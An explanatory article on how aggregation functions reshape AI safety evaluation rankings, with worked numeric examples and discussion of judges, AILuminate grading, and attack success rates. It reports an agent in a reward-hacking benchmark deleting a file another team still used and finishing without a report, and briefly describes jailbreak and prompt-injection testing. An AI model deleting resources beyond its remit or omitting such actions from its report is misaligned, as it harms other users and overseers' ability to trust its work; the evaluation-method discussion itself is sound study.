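# How the Choice of Aggregation Function Shapes Safety Evaluation Results Across Models

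## What an aggregation function does to a table of safety scores

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developer or the public would not want. Evaluators send the model harmful or risky requests and decide which of its responses are unsafe. One evaluation can yield thousands of these decisions, covering several models, many kinds of harm and several ways of attacking each model. Most readers see only one number per model, often in a ranked list.

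An *aggregation function*, or *rule*, is the formula that combines a model's many scores into one. Examples include the ordinary average, the minimum, which keeps only a model's worst score, and the share of requests on which at least one of ten attempts gets through. Two rules can produce different safety rankings from the same results, so a ranking depends on the rule as well as on the models.

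### The table and its axes

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tests whether a language model stays safe when it is built into a scientific agent by adding a *harness* of prompts, tools and control software for chemistry or biology. The researchers ran four OpenAI models, each on its own and inside five harnesses, for a total of 24 systems. Every system received 50 harmful chemistry requests in four forms: as written, inside a scientific role-play, rephrased in the past tense, and through PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's earlier answers. For each of the first three forms, they collected three responses per request, and three judges graded each response, which gave 10,800 responses and 32,400 verdicts.

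The table has an axis for systems and further axes for requests, attacks, repeated samples and judges. Many evaluations add another for tasks or hazard categories, such as harassment or sexual content. A ranking needs one number per system, so the aggregation function has to combine the scores across all the other axes.

Lee and colleagues collapse the axes of their table one at a time. They merge the three judges' verdicts into one, then count a request as a success for the attacker if any of its three sampled responses was harmful. Next, they calculate the share of the 50 requests that succeeded. For their opening chart, they compare this share for each harness with that of the bare model and keep the largest increase across all forms of attack. Each bar therefore combines an "at least one" rule, an average and a maximum, in that order. Other teams collapse the same axes differently. For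 example, *CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that write and run code, calculates a model's overall figure by dividing total successful attacks by total trials, so scenarios with more trials have more influence.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, propose drawing the whole process as a tree. The raw data sit at the leaves, and each node above them holds a summary of its children, under whatever function the evaluator picks for that node. Their smallest example has four data points, with 1 and 3 under one branch and 2 and 2 under the other. If every node takes the mean, both branches come out at 2 and so does the top. If every node takes the maximum, the first branch comes out at 3, the second at 2, and the top at 3. The leaves have not changed, but a tie has become a lead. (The order in which the axes go can matter too.)

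### What one entry records

The smallest entry in the table is a yes-or-no verdict from a *judge*, the person or model that reads a request and the response to it and decides whether the response is unsafe. Some judges give graded marks, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service agents, an attack succeeds when the evaluator gives a mark of 4 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5. Responses with marks of 0 and 3 are therefore both recorded as zero in the table, and later averaging cannot recover the difference.

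The verdicts yield three rates. The *safety score* is the share of responses that the judge rates safe. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The *failure rate* is one minus the safety score. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that an attack succeeded, under a stated way of counting success. With 50 goals and three responses to each, the failure rate is a share of 150 responses, while the ASR is a share of 50 goals and also needs a rule for how much one success in three tries counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks rather than goals.

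Lee and colleagues found that bare GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the requests in their original wording, while the judges found harm in 2.7% of its responses. Inside a harness named DrugAgent, the same model refused 8.7% and produced harm in 1.3%. Adding the harness therefore makes the model look much less safe when safety is scored by refusals, but slightly safer when it is scored by harmful output. An incomplete or botched answer can count as neither a refusal nor a harmful response, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

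Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly across models. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful responses is α. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single responses the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their worked example two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet one system measures at 60% and the other at 46%. The arithmetic works out if the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second.

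Gaps of this size occur in practice. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common judge models on more than five million responses and found model-specific biases of up to 24%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge model's preference between two sources by up to 98%. The choice of judge can even change which model ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports that on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of agents' task success rather than their safety, expert labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first. An aggregation function takes the judge's verdicts as given, so everything below assumes they are accurate enough to be worth averaging.

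### The power mean

Suppose the evaluators have already collapsed prompts, samples and judges, and hold one safety score per task for each model. The tasks come next. Several of the usual rules for that step belong to one family, the *power mean*. For n positive scores x₁ to xₙ it is

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}.$$

The exponent r determines which mean the formula gives. At r = 1 it gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As r approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At r = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. The result approaches the lowest score as r falls towards minus infinity and the highest score as r rises towards plus infinity. A lower r gives a lower result unless a model has the same score on every task, in which case every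 r gives that score.

A power mean transforms each score, averages the transformed values and then reverses the transformation. At r = 1 the scores are left unchanged, so a point lost on any task lowers the mean by the same amount. At r = −1 the transformation is the reciprocal, which stretches the distances between low scores and compresses those between high ones. A ten-point drop from 0.99 to 0.89 raises the reciprocal by 0.11, while the same drop from 0.60 to 0.50 raises it by 0.33. As r decreases further, the stretching increases until the lowest score's transformed value makes up nearly the whole sum.

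A small gain on a weak score raises the power mean with exponent r by (strong score ÷ weak score)^(1−r) times as much as the same gain on a strong score. For scores of 0.99 and 0.60, this factor is 1 at r = 1, 1.65 at r = 0, 2.7 at r = −1 and about 250 at r = −10. The exponent therefore controls *compensation*, which is how much a good score on one task can make up for a bad score on another. The arithmetic mean (r = 1) allows compensation at a fixed rate, and the minimum allows none.

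### Three models, four tasks

A made-up example shows how much can hang on this. Three models have taken the same four safety tasks, with these safety scores:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Model A is close to perfect on three tasks and fails 40% of the time on the fourth. B fails roughly one time in eight wherever one looks. C is a milder version of A. Five rules give five sets of results:

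| Rule | A | B | C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.985 | 0.875 | 0.945 | A |
| Arithmetic mean (r = 1) | 0.890 | 0.875 | 0.888 | A |
| Geometric mean (r → 0) | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.880 | C |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.872 | B |
| Minimum (r → −∞) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | B |

Each model ranks first for some range of the exponent r. A leads when r is above about 0.76, C leads between there and about −0.65, and B leads below that. B's aggregate score hardly changes with r because its task scores are nearly equal. The ranking changes because lowering r gives more weight to A's and C's low scores on task 4.

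The median, which is not a power mean, is the middle score after sorting, or the average of the middle two when there are four scores. A's score on task 4 could therefore fall from 0.60 to zero without changing A's median of 0.985.

The margins matter as much as the order. If each task had 100 prompts with one response to each, A would have 356 safe responses out of 400 and C would have 355, so A would lead under the arithmetic mean by a single response. Under the minimum, B leads C by 17 points. Someone who distrusts the judge, or suspects that a rerun would give slightly different results, has much more reason to doubt A's lead than B's.

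### What the number is an estimate of

All five rules compute their scores correctly, but they measure different things. Statisticians call the number computed from the data an *estimate* and the quantity in the world that it is supposed to estimate an *estimand*. Huang stresses that the same runs can support several scores with different estimands, and that a ranking under one estimand should not be presented as a ranking under another.

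Even a plain average can mean more than one thing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a model's empirical error, computed on the benchmark's items, from its expected error on new data, which people infer from the first. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its announcement of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). It separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two have similar point estimates but different uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly in the wider population. This matters for safety tests because their datasets usually contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according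 to Beyer and colleagues, who calculate that 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%.

More prompts would narrow that interval but wouldn't settle which quantity it estimates, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research take up. They start from a *threat model* with three parts, which are a success criterion that defines precisely what counts as undesirable behaviour, a distribution of harmful goals that attackers might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. A real evaluation approximates the criterion with a judge and the distribution with the prompts in its dataset. The aggregation step then fixes the mathematical form of the quantity being estimated. If evaluators draw one response per goal and average, they estimate the *one-shot rate*, the chance that a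 single response to a randomly drawn goal is harmful. If they draw K responses per goal and count the goal whenever any of them is harmful, they estimate the *at-least-once rate*. These rates measure different properties of the model, even when the goals and the criterion are the same.

Comparing two attack success rates therefore requires two things. The first is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate is a sound measurement of its estimand. Bad judges and unrepresentative prompts undermine it. The second is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the estimands are worth comparing as evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical example of comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unsound however many patients were studied. They find the same mismatch in published work on jailbreaks (attacks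 that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), where one method got hundreds of tries per goal and the other got one. Such mismatches are hard to catch from outside because many papers define their success rate ambiguously and omit its computation from their released code.

In the chemistry study, putting GPT-5.6-Luna in a harness named STELLA lowered the one-shot rate of harmful responses to past-tense requests but raised the at-least-once rate. The bare model's responses were harmful 26.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% for STELLA. At least one of three responses was harmful for 36% of requests to the bare model and 40% of requests to STELLA. These percentages convert to 40 harmful responses over 18 requests for the bare model and 34 over 20 for STELLA, so STELLA's harmful responses were fewer but spread over more requests.

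Lee and colleagues' tables allow 60 such comparisons between a harness and its bare model. In six of them the two rates give opposite results, and each time the harness looks better one-shot and worse at-least-once. All six gaps are four points or less on either measure, and with 50 requests and three runs, some may be due to chance. Large differences appear under both measures. For example, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate on unaltered requests from 1.3% to 50.0% one-shot and from 2% to 72% at-least-once.

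A developer's own documents can report several different safety measures for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of acceptable outputs on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 real conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. For jailbreaks, it reports the defending model's worst-case success rate, but for one set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), it reports the attacker's average success rate. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. Even if every figure is correct, a reader who wants to know whether the model is safer than its predecessor has to choose which ones to compare.

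Coherence is also a problem across tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing success rates between hazard categories because dataset builders rarely calibrate the difficulty of the prompts, so a model may face easy prompts on one hazard and hard ones on another. In the example above, all three models took the same task 4, so comparing them on that task is fair. It is less clear whether A's 0.60 on task 4 is really worse than its 0.99 on task 1, and some aggregation rules depend on the answer more than others. Suppose task 4 had been a little easier and every model had scored 0.10 higher on it. Under the arithmetic mean, each total rises by 0.025 and the ranking doesn't change. Under the harmonic mean, C overtakes B for first place, with 0.907 to B's 0.898, even though the gaps between the models on each task are the same as before.

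## The arithmetic mean and the weights inside it

The average failure rate over all prompts estimates how often a model will fail on a single try at prompts drawn in the same proportions as the test set. Those proportions act as the weights in the average. A model with an average of 4% should fail on about 40 out of 1,000 such prompts.

Suppose a test has H categories. Category h has nₕ of the N prompts, and the model's failure rate on it is fₕ. The average over all prompts is

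$$\frac{\text{unsafe responses}}{N}=\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h f_h,\qquad w_h=\frac{n_h}{N}.$$

The mean over all prompts weights each category by its share of the prompts, though people tend to call it an unweighted average. Averaging the H category rates instead gives each category a weight of 1/H. These weights are also a choice, because they depend on how the evaluators divided harms into categories. Splitting fraud into online fraud and investment fraud nearly doubles fraud's total weight, and leaving a harm out gives it a weight of zero.

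### Two averages of the same results

The three made-up models show how much this can matter. In this version, their scores on each task are unchanged, but tasks 1 to 3 have 100 prompts each and task 4, on which model A does badly, has 200.

| Model | Safe responses out of 500 | Average over prompts | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 416 | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| B | 437 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| C | 425 | 0.850 | 0.888 |

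The order reverses completely. A is the safest model if each task counts equally and the least safe if each prompt does.

The leader changes before task 4 doubles in size. With 100 prompts in each of the other tasks, A leads the average over prompts when task 4 has fewer than 110 prompts, C leads from 110 to 129, and B leads from 130. The lead passed from A to C to B in the same way when the exponent of the power mean was lowered, because both changes put more weight on the task where A and C are weak. Adding 30 prompts to one category because they were easy to write can therefore change the ranking as much as changing the formula.

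### Full compensation

With 100 prompts per task, model A fails 27 more times than model B on task 4 but 33 fewer times on the other three. The arithmetic mean lets better results on some tasks fully offset worse results on others, so A ranks higher.

A model that was perfect on three tasks and failed half the time on the fourth would score 0.875, the same as B. Someone choosing between the two models would surely want to know which was which, but they couldn't tell from the mean.

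### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first full version. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and unqualified advice on health, law, money or elections. According to MLCommons, the official test in version 1.1 has 1,000 prompts per hazard in each language. A group of judge models classifies each response as violating the benchmark's standard or not.

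Each system gets a grade for every hazard and one overall grade. Ghosh and colleagues base the overall grade on the individual responses rather than the twelve hazard grades, dividing the number of violations by the total number of responses. Since every hazard has the same number of prompts, the result equals the average of the twelve hazard rates, each with a weight of one twelfth. A reply that gives financial advice without a disclaimer therefore counts as much as one that helps someone build a chemical weapon.

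The percentage then becomes a grade, mostly by comparison with a reference system:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Under half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Ghosh and colleagues build the reference from the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two scores. They do this separately for the overall rate and for each hazard.

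Compensation works here just as it does for model A. Suppose the reference violates the standard 2% of the time on every hazard. A system with a rate of 0.9% on eleven hazards and 15% on the twelfth has an overall rate of about 2.1%. It would be graded Very Good on eleven hazards, Poor on one and Good overall. Even an overall grade of Excellent allows up to 11 violations in 12,000 responses, and all 11 could be on indiscriminate weapons. The hazard grades are designed to expose such cases, so a reader who looks only at the overall grade will miss them.

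The composite reference also allows a system to be graded Good on every hazard but only Fair overall. Suppose one reference model violates the standard on 1% of prompts for six hazards and 3% for the other six, and the second model does the reverse. Each has an overall rate of 2%, but the worse rate on each hazard is 3%. A system with a rate of 3.2% on every hazard would be Good on all twelve, at 1.07 times the 3% reference, but only Fair overall, at 1.6 times the 2% reference.

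### What a relative grade means

A grade of Good means that a system violated the standard about as often as a good small open model of its time, but it doesn't give the actual rate. Good covers roughly 1% to 3% if the reference rate is 2%, and 5% to 15% if it is 10%. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over the years, so a system that never changes could drop a grade. MLCommons warns on its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, that a good grade indicates low risk relative to the reference, within the tested scope, and doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

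The first results, for models from 2024, show how coarse the scale is. Gemma 2 9b, which is small and open enough to qualify as a reference model, received the same Very Good grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grade shows only that both had less than half the reference's violations.

One argument for relative grades is that they reduce the effect of judge error, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error they have observed. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which produced many false alarms, and they point out that the reference models' scores contain the same bias. But dividing by the reference rate removes only part of that bias. If judges caught every violation and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses, a system with a true violation rate of 1% would measure at 2.98%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% would measure at 5.92%. The true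 ratio of 0.25 would be graded Very Good, but the measured ratio of 0.503 would be graded Good. The ratio moves towards 1 because false alarms add a similar amount to both rates. These judges would also prevent any system from being graded Excellent, since even a perfectly safe one would measure at 2%.

MLCommons also has a jailbreak benchmark that measures degradation, meaning how far a system's safety falls when requests come with an attack. The score compares each system with its own baseline, so it can flatter a system whose baseline is poor. If one system falls from 98% safe responses to 80% under attack and another falls from 70% to 60%, the second has the smaller drop, 10 points against 18, but is less safe in both conditions. A system that complied with every harmful request even without an attack would show no degradation. The drop is useful to a developer who wants to know how much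 an attack reduces safety, but a buyer needs the score under attack.

### An average over 25 scenarios

A more recent example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of its own safety tests, launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system through a shortcut without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

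The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Each scenario therefore has a weight of 4%, so an environment with more scenarios has more weight in the score. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

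Faisal describes these figures as shares of scenarios, but they can't be, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. The difference matters because "cheats in 4% of scenarios" suggests that the other 96% are safe, while a share of runs doesn't show how many scenarios are safe.

The average puts some limits on the rates in individual scenarios. Fable's 25 cheating rates must add up to about 103 percentage points, so it might have cheated every time in one scenario and hardly ever elsewhere, or about one time in 24 everywhere. A company could work around the first pattern by keeping the agent away from one kind of task, but the second would require checks on everything. Astra's rates add up to 20 points, which could be one scenario where it cheats in a fifth of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates add up to 1,570 points, so it must have cheated at least once in 16 or more of the scenarios.

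Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but the equal scores don't show whether it cheats in the same scenarios as Fable. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which narrows the possibilities, but an environment contains more than two scenarios on average. The scores are also uncertain. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences between models are in doubt, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is far outside that interval.

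### When the mean is the right number

The case for the arithmetic mean rests on expected harm. Let qₕ be the share of real requests that fall into category h, and cₕ the harm that an average failure there causes. If harms add up, so that ten failures do ten times the damage of one, the expected harm per request is

$$\sum_h q_h\,c_h\,f_h.$$

This is an arithmetic mean with particular weights. When the test set has the same mix of prompts as real use and every failure is equally bad, it equals the average over prompts multiplied by a constant. Full compensation is then correct. If A and B each served a million customers under these conditions, A's customers would suffer fewer harms in total, and it would be strange to prefer B just because its failures were more evenly spread.

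The mean also has a low sampling error, because every response contributes to it. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when the prompts are a random sample. With 100 prompts per task and equal weights, the standard error of A's mean is 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 points for its score on task 4 alone. For a system whose true rate is 2% on every AILuminate hazard, the standard error is about 0.13 points for the overall rate and 0.44 points for a single hazard. Averaging reduces only this random error, and doesn't correct for a biased judge or for prompts that are unlike real requests.

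It is hard to match a test's prompts to real use. MLCommons paid companies to write the AILuminate prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use recorded conversations instead, given users' privacy and the nature of the requests. The prompts are spread evenly over hazards and types of user, while real requests surely aren't, so the average is an expected rate for an artificial population. OpenAI's forecast of policy violations per 100,000 real conversation turns comes closer to expected harm because its weights come from traffic, although it still counts all violations equally, regardless of severity.

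### Unequal harm and chosen prompts

Some failures are far worse than others. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' unverified public reports of misbehaving AI agents and uses a language model to label them. Of 3,607 reports, the model labelled 40.7% negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a negligible incident counts as 0, a minor one as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, the 121 severe incidents account for about 62% of the harm. These weights are invented, and the shares are not rates because people choose what to post, but a plain count of incidents would still mostly measure the ones that did little damage.

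Severity weights can repair this without giving up the mean. In the running example, making a failure on task 4 count 30% more than any other has the same effect as giving that task 130 prompts, and B becomes the safest model. But it is hard to agree on the weights. A factor of 1.3 changes the winner here, and people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how severe an explosives recipe is compared with a hateful joke. Some harms also aren't additive. Once a model has given someone a working method for making a weapon, repeating it to the same person adds little harm.

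Adversaries cause a deeper problem because, unlike ordinary users, they look for a model's weak spots and exploit them. An attacker who will settle for any failure and finds out about task 4 will see model A fail 40% of the time, C 30% and B 13%. A's average of 11% is far below the rate this attacker gets. AILuminate simulates naive or moderately knowledgeable users, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted the attack to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

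In a preliminary study by the testing company PRISM Eval, an automated search raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. No single set of weights can represent the prompts attackers send, because the mix depends on the model they are attacking.

Attackers also differ from each other. In Gray Swan's public attack competition of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. Only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. Part of this gap may come from effort, since some participants probably gave up after a handful of messages. The 2.8% is a sound estimate of the chance that a random message from that crowd breaks a model, but a developer worried about one skilled and persistent attacker needs a different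 number.

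## Geometric and harmonic means

An evaluator who doesn't want model A's near-perfect scores on three tasks to offset its 40% failure rate on the fourth can use a stricter average, usually the geometric mean (G) or the harmonic mean (H). G is the nth root of the product of the n task scores, and H is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, gives the example of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30 in three categories. Its arithmetic mean is 70.0 and its geometric mean is 62.4. The paper reports a harmonic mean of 50.6, but its own formula gives 54.0. If both scores of 90 rose to 100, the arithmetic mean would rise by 6.7 points, the geometric mean by 4.5 and the harmonic mean by 2.3.

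In the running example, A drops from first place to last under either of the stricter means. Perfect scores on tasks 1 to 3 would raise its geometric mean from 0.871 to 0.880, level with C, and its harmonic mean from 0.850 to 0.857, still below B's 0.875.

*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that make long videos, uses the geometric mean instead of the minimum because the minimum does not reflect improvements outside the worst dimension, while the geometric mean does. In its example, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05 have the same arithmetic mean as three scores of 0.6, but a geometric mean of 0.335.

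These examples contain very low scores. Safety scores are often close to 1, and there the stricter means have little effect. A model with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 fails five times as often on the last task as on the others. Its arithmetic mean is 0.9800, its geometric mean 0.9798 and its harmonic mean 0.9797. An evaluator who adopted the harmonic mean to expose that weak task would get almost nothing for the trouble. (Even on ATLAS, where scores vary far more, the choice among the three means barely moves the ranking.)

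### What the two means measure

If a user sends one randomly chosen request from each of the four tasks, the chance that all four responses are safe is the product of the model's four scores, which is 60.0% for C, 58.6% for B and 57.6% for A. The geometric mean is the fourth root of this product. Taking the root preserves the order, so ranking models by geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the chance that all four responses are safe. However, A's geometric mean of 0.871 does not mean that 87.1% of any set of responses is safe.

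That claim can be tested, and it would be easier to understand if evaluators published the product itself. But it assumes a user sends one request of each kind, which hardly anyone does. The product also shrinks as evaluators add tasks. For example, a model that scores 0.98 on each of 12 hazards has a 78% chance of getting through all 12 without a failure. The estimates are also noisy. With 100 prompts per task, the standard error of A's 57.6% is about 5 points, twice the gap between A and C.

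The harmonic mean reflects how many requests an evaluator would have to send, on average, to get one safe response on each task. The total is 4.71 requests for A, 4.59 for C and 4.57 for B, and dividing four, the number of tasks, by these totals gives the harmonic means. It is hard to think of a safety question that this answers, because the unsafe responses along the way are the harm, and the calculation counts them only as extra requests.

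### Zeros and small constants

If all of A's responses on task 4 were unsafe, the product of its scores, and therefore its geometric mean, would be zero regardless of its other scores. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, and evaluators conventionally set it to zero as well. Under either mean, A would tie with a model that failed every prompt on every task.

To avoid this, evaluators put a small constant in place of the zero or add one to every score. *VAHBench* raises any score below the constant to the constant. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, does the same with a constant of one billionth and describes the effect on other scores as negligible. But for a model with a zero, the size of the constant largely determines the result. With scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and zero, A would get:

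| Constant | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.313 | 0.039 |
| 0.001 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| 0.00001 | 0.056 | 0.00004 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.006 | 0.000000004 |

Under the geometric mean, A ranks as safer than a terrible model that scores 0.10 on every task if the constant is 0.001, but as less safe if the constant is 0.00001. A programmer who picked either value just to stop the code from crashing would therefore have decided the ranking.

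A tiny constant also makes the score too sensitive to single responses. With 100 prompts on task 4 and a constant of 0.00001, one safe response would raise A's geometric mean from 0.056 to 0.313. But a test with no safe responses in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, so the two results are barely distinguishable statistically. A constant based on the number of prompts, such as half a response in 100, would at least reflect what the test can detect.

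### Air traffic control

The constant matters most when every entry is 0 or 1. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight language models extract the content of air traffic controllers' instructions. For each of 500 utterances, the models had to identify the action, such as a change of altitude, and its details, such as the aircraft's callsign, the new altitude and any condition on when to act. The researchers weighted the details using severity ratings from 40 controllers.

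They then scored each action in two ways. Let wᵢ be the weight of detail i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if it didn't. The linear action-risk score is the recovered share of the weight. The geometric one is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\log(\varepsilon+m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=10^{-5}.$$

A recovered detail adds almost nothing to the sum, because log(1 + ε) is nearly zero, while a missed one adds wᵢ log ε. The geometric score for an action is therefore about ε raised to the power of the missed share of the weight. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes "singapore tower" instead of "singapore ground" and misses 8% of the weight, which gives a linear score of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39. A wrong flight level gives a linear score of 0.68 and a geometric score of 0.02.

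With a constant of 0.001, the same formula would give about 0.57 and 0.11. Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant across four orders of magnitude left their scores and rankings unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. Since the entries are all zeros and ones, the constant alone determines how much a partial mistake lowers the score.

Six of the eight models have the same rank under both scores. The other two, which are neighbours, swap places:

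| Model | Linear | Geometric | Utterances with everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.667 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
| qwen-plus | 0.639 | 0.343 | 27.8% |

The last column suggests why. As the constant shrinks, the geometric score approaches the share of actions with no mistakes. Gpt-4o-mini recovered more of the weighted details overall, but qwen-plus got more instructions completely right. For a pilot, an instruction with one wrong detail may be no better than one with three, which is a decent reason to prefer the geometric score here.

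The swap is fragile, since the geometric scores differ by 0.005 on 500 utterances. gpt-4o-mini is ahead again, by 0.408 to 0.393, under a gentler exponential penalty. It also leads on the geometric score, by 0.589 to 0.481, when the conditions on when to act are optional.

The controllers' own judgements provide better evidence for the geometric score. Chang and colleagues had controllers rate how acceptable 200 of the outputs were, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score and 0.59 with the linear one. When controllers chose between pairs of outputs, the geometric score matched their choice 76% of the time, compared with 64% for the linear score. Few safety benchmarks have this kind of evidence for their choice of mean.

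### Averaging safety or averaging failure

Under the arithmetic mean, it makes no difference whether evaluators average safety scores or failure rates. The mean of 1 − xᵢ is one minus the mean of xᵢ, so the model with the highest average safety must have the lowest average failure. The geometric and harmonic means don't have this property:

| Model | G of safety scores | G of failure rates | H of safety scores | H of failure rates |
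|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.871 | 0.030 | 0.850 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.880 | 0.077 | 0.872 | 0.062 |

Model A ranks as the least safe in both safety columns, where higher is better, and as the safest in both failure columns, where lower is better. Both pairs of columns use the same results and formulas.

Multiplying failure rates gives the chance that a model fails on all four requests in a row. That chance is less than one in a million for A, which almost never fails on tasks 1 to 3, and about one in 4,100 for B. A geometric mean of failure rates therefore ranks models by how rarely they fail on every task at once, which is surely not what a safety evaluator wants to know.

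Both means give extra weight to low numbers, which are the bad results in a table of safety scores but the good ones in a table of failure rates. At A's scores, a one-point change on task 4 moves the geometric mean of safety 1.65 times as much as a one-point change on task 1, but moves the geometric mean of failure only one fortieth as much.

Zeros make this worse. If A had no failures on task 1, its geometric mean failure rate would be zero, a perfect result, even though it still failed 40% of the time on task 4. Good models often pass every prompt in a category, so tables of failure rates are likely to contain zeros.

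To limit compensation among failure rates, an evaluator needs a power mean with an exponent above 1, which gives extra weight to high rates. With an exponent of 2 (the root mean square), the aggregate failure rates are 0.125 for B, 0.156 for C and 0.200 for A.

Health economists have the same difficulty when they measure inequality. *When the technical is also normative* gives an example in which a standard index of the gap between rich and poor is 0.095 when calculated from health and −0.152 when calculated from ill-health. The sign should flip, but the size changes too, so the choice can alter which population looks more unequal. Some economists accept only indices that avoid this problem. Among the power means, only the arithmetic mean would pass such a test.

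Combining rates into one score causes problems when higher is better for some and worse for others. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) converts over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, into a compliance rate before taking its harmonic mean with safety. Without that step, a model with 95% safety would score 95 if it refused 95% of harmless requests, but 9.5 if it refused 5% of them.

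### Safety and usefulness in one score

Safety work uses geometric and harmonic means mainly to combine safety with usefulness. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging models, includes a plain average of the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 50 on this average, but both would score zero under the harmonic mean. HiveTrace uses the harmonic mean in a leaderboard for guardrails, the filters that screen content for a model. It combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of safe content let through, then takes the harmonic mean of the results across datasets.

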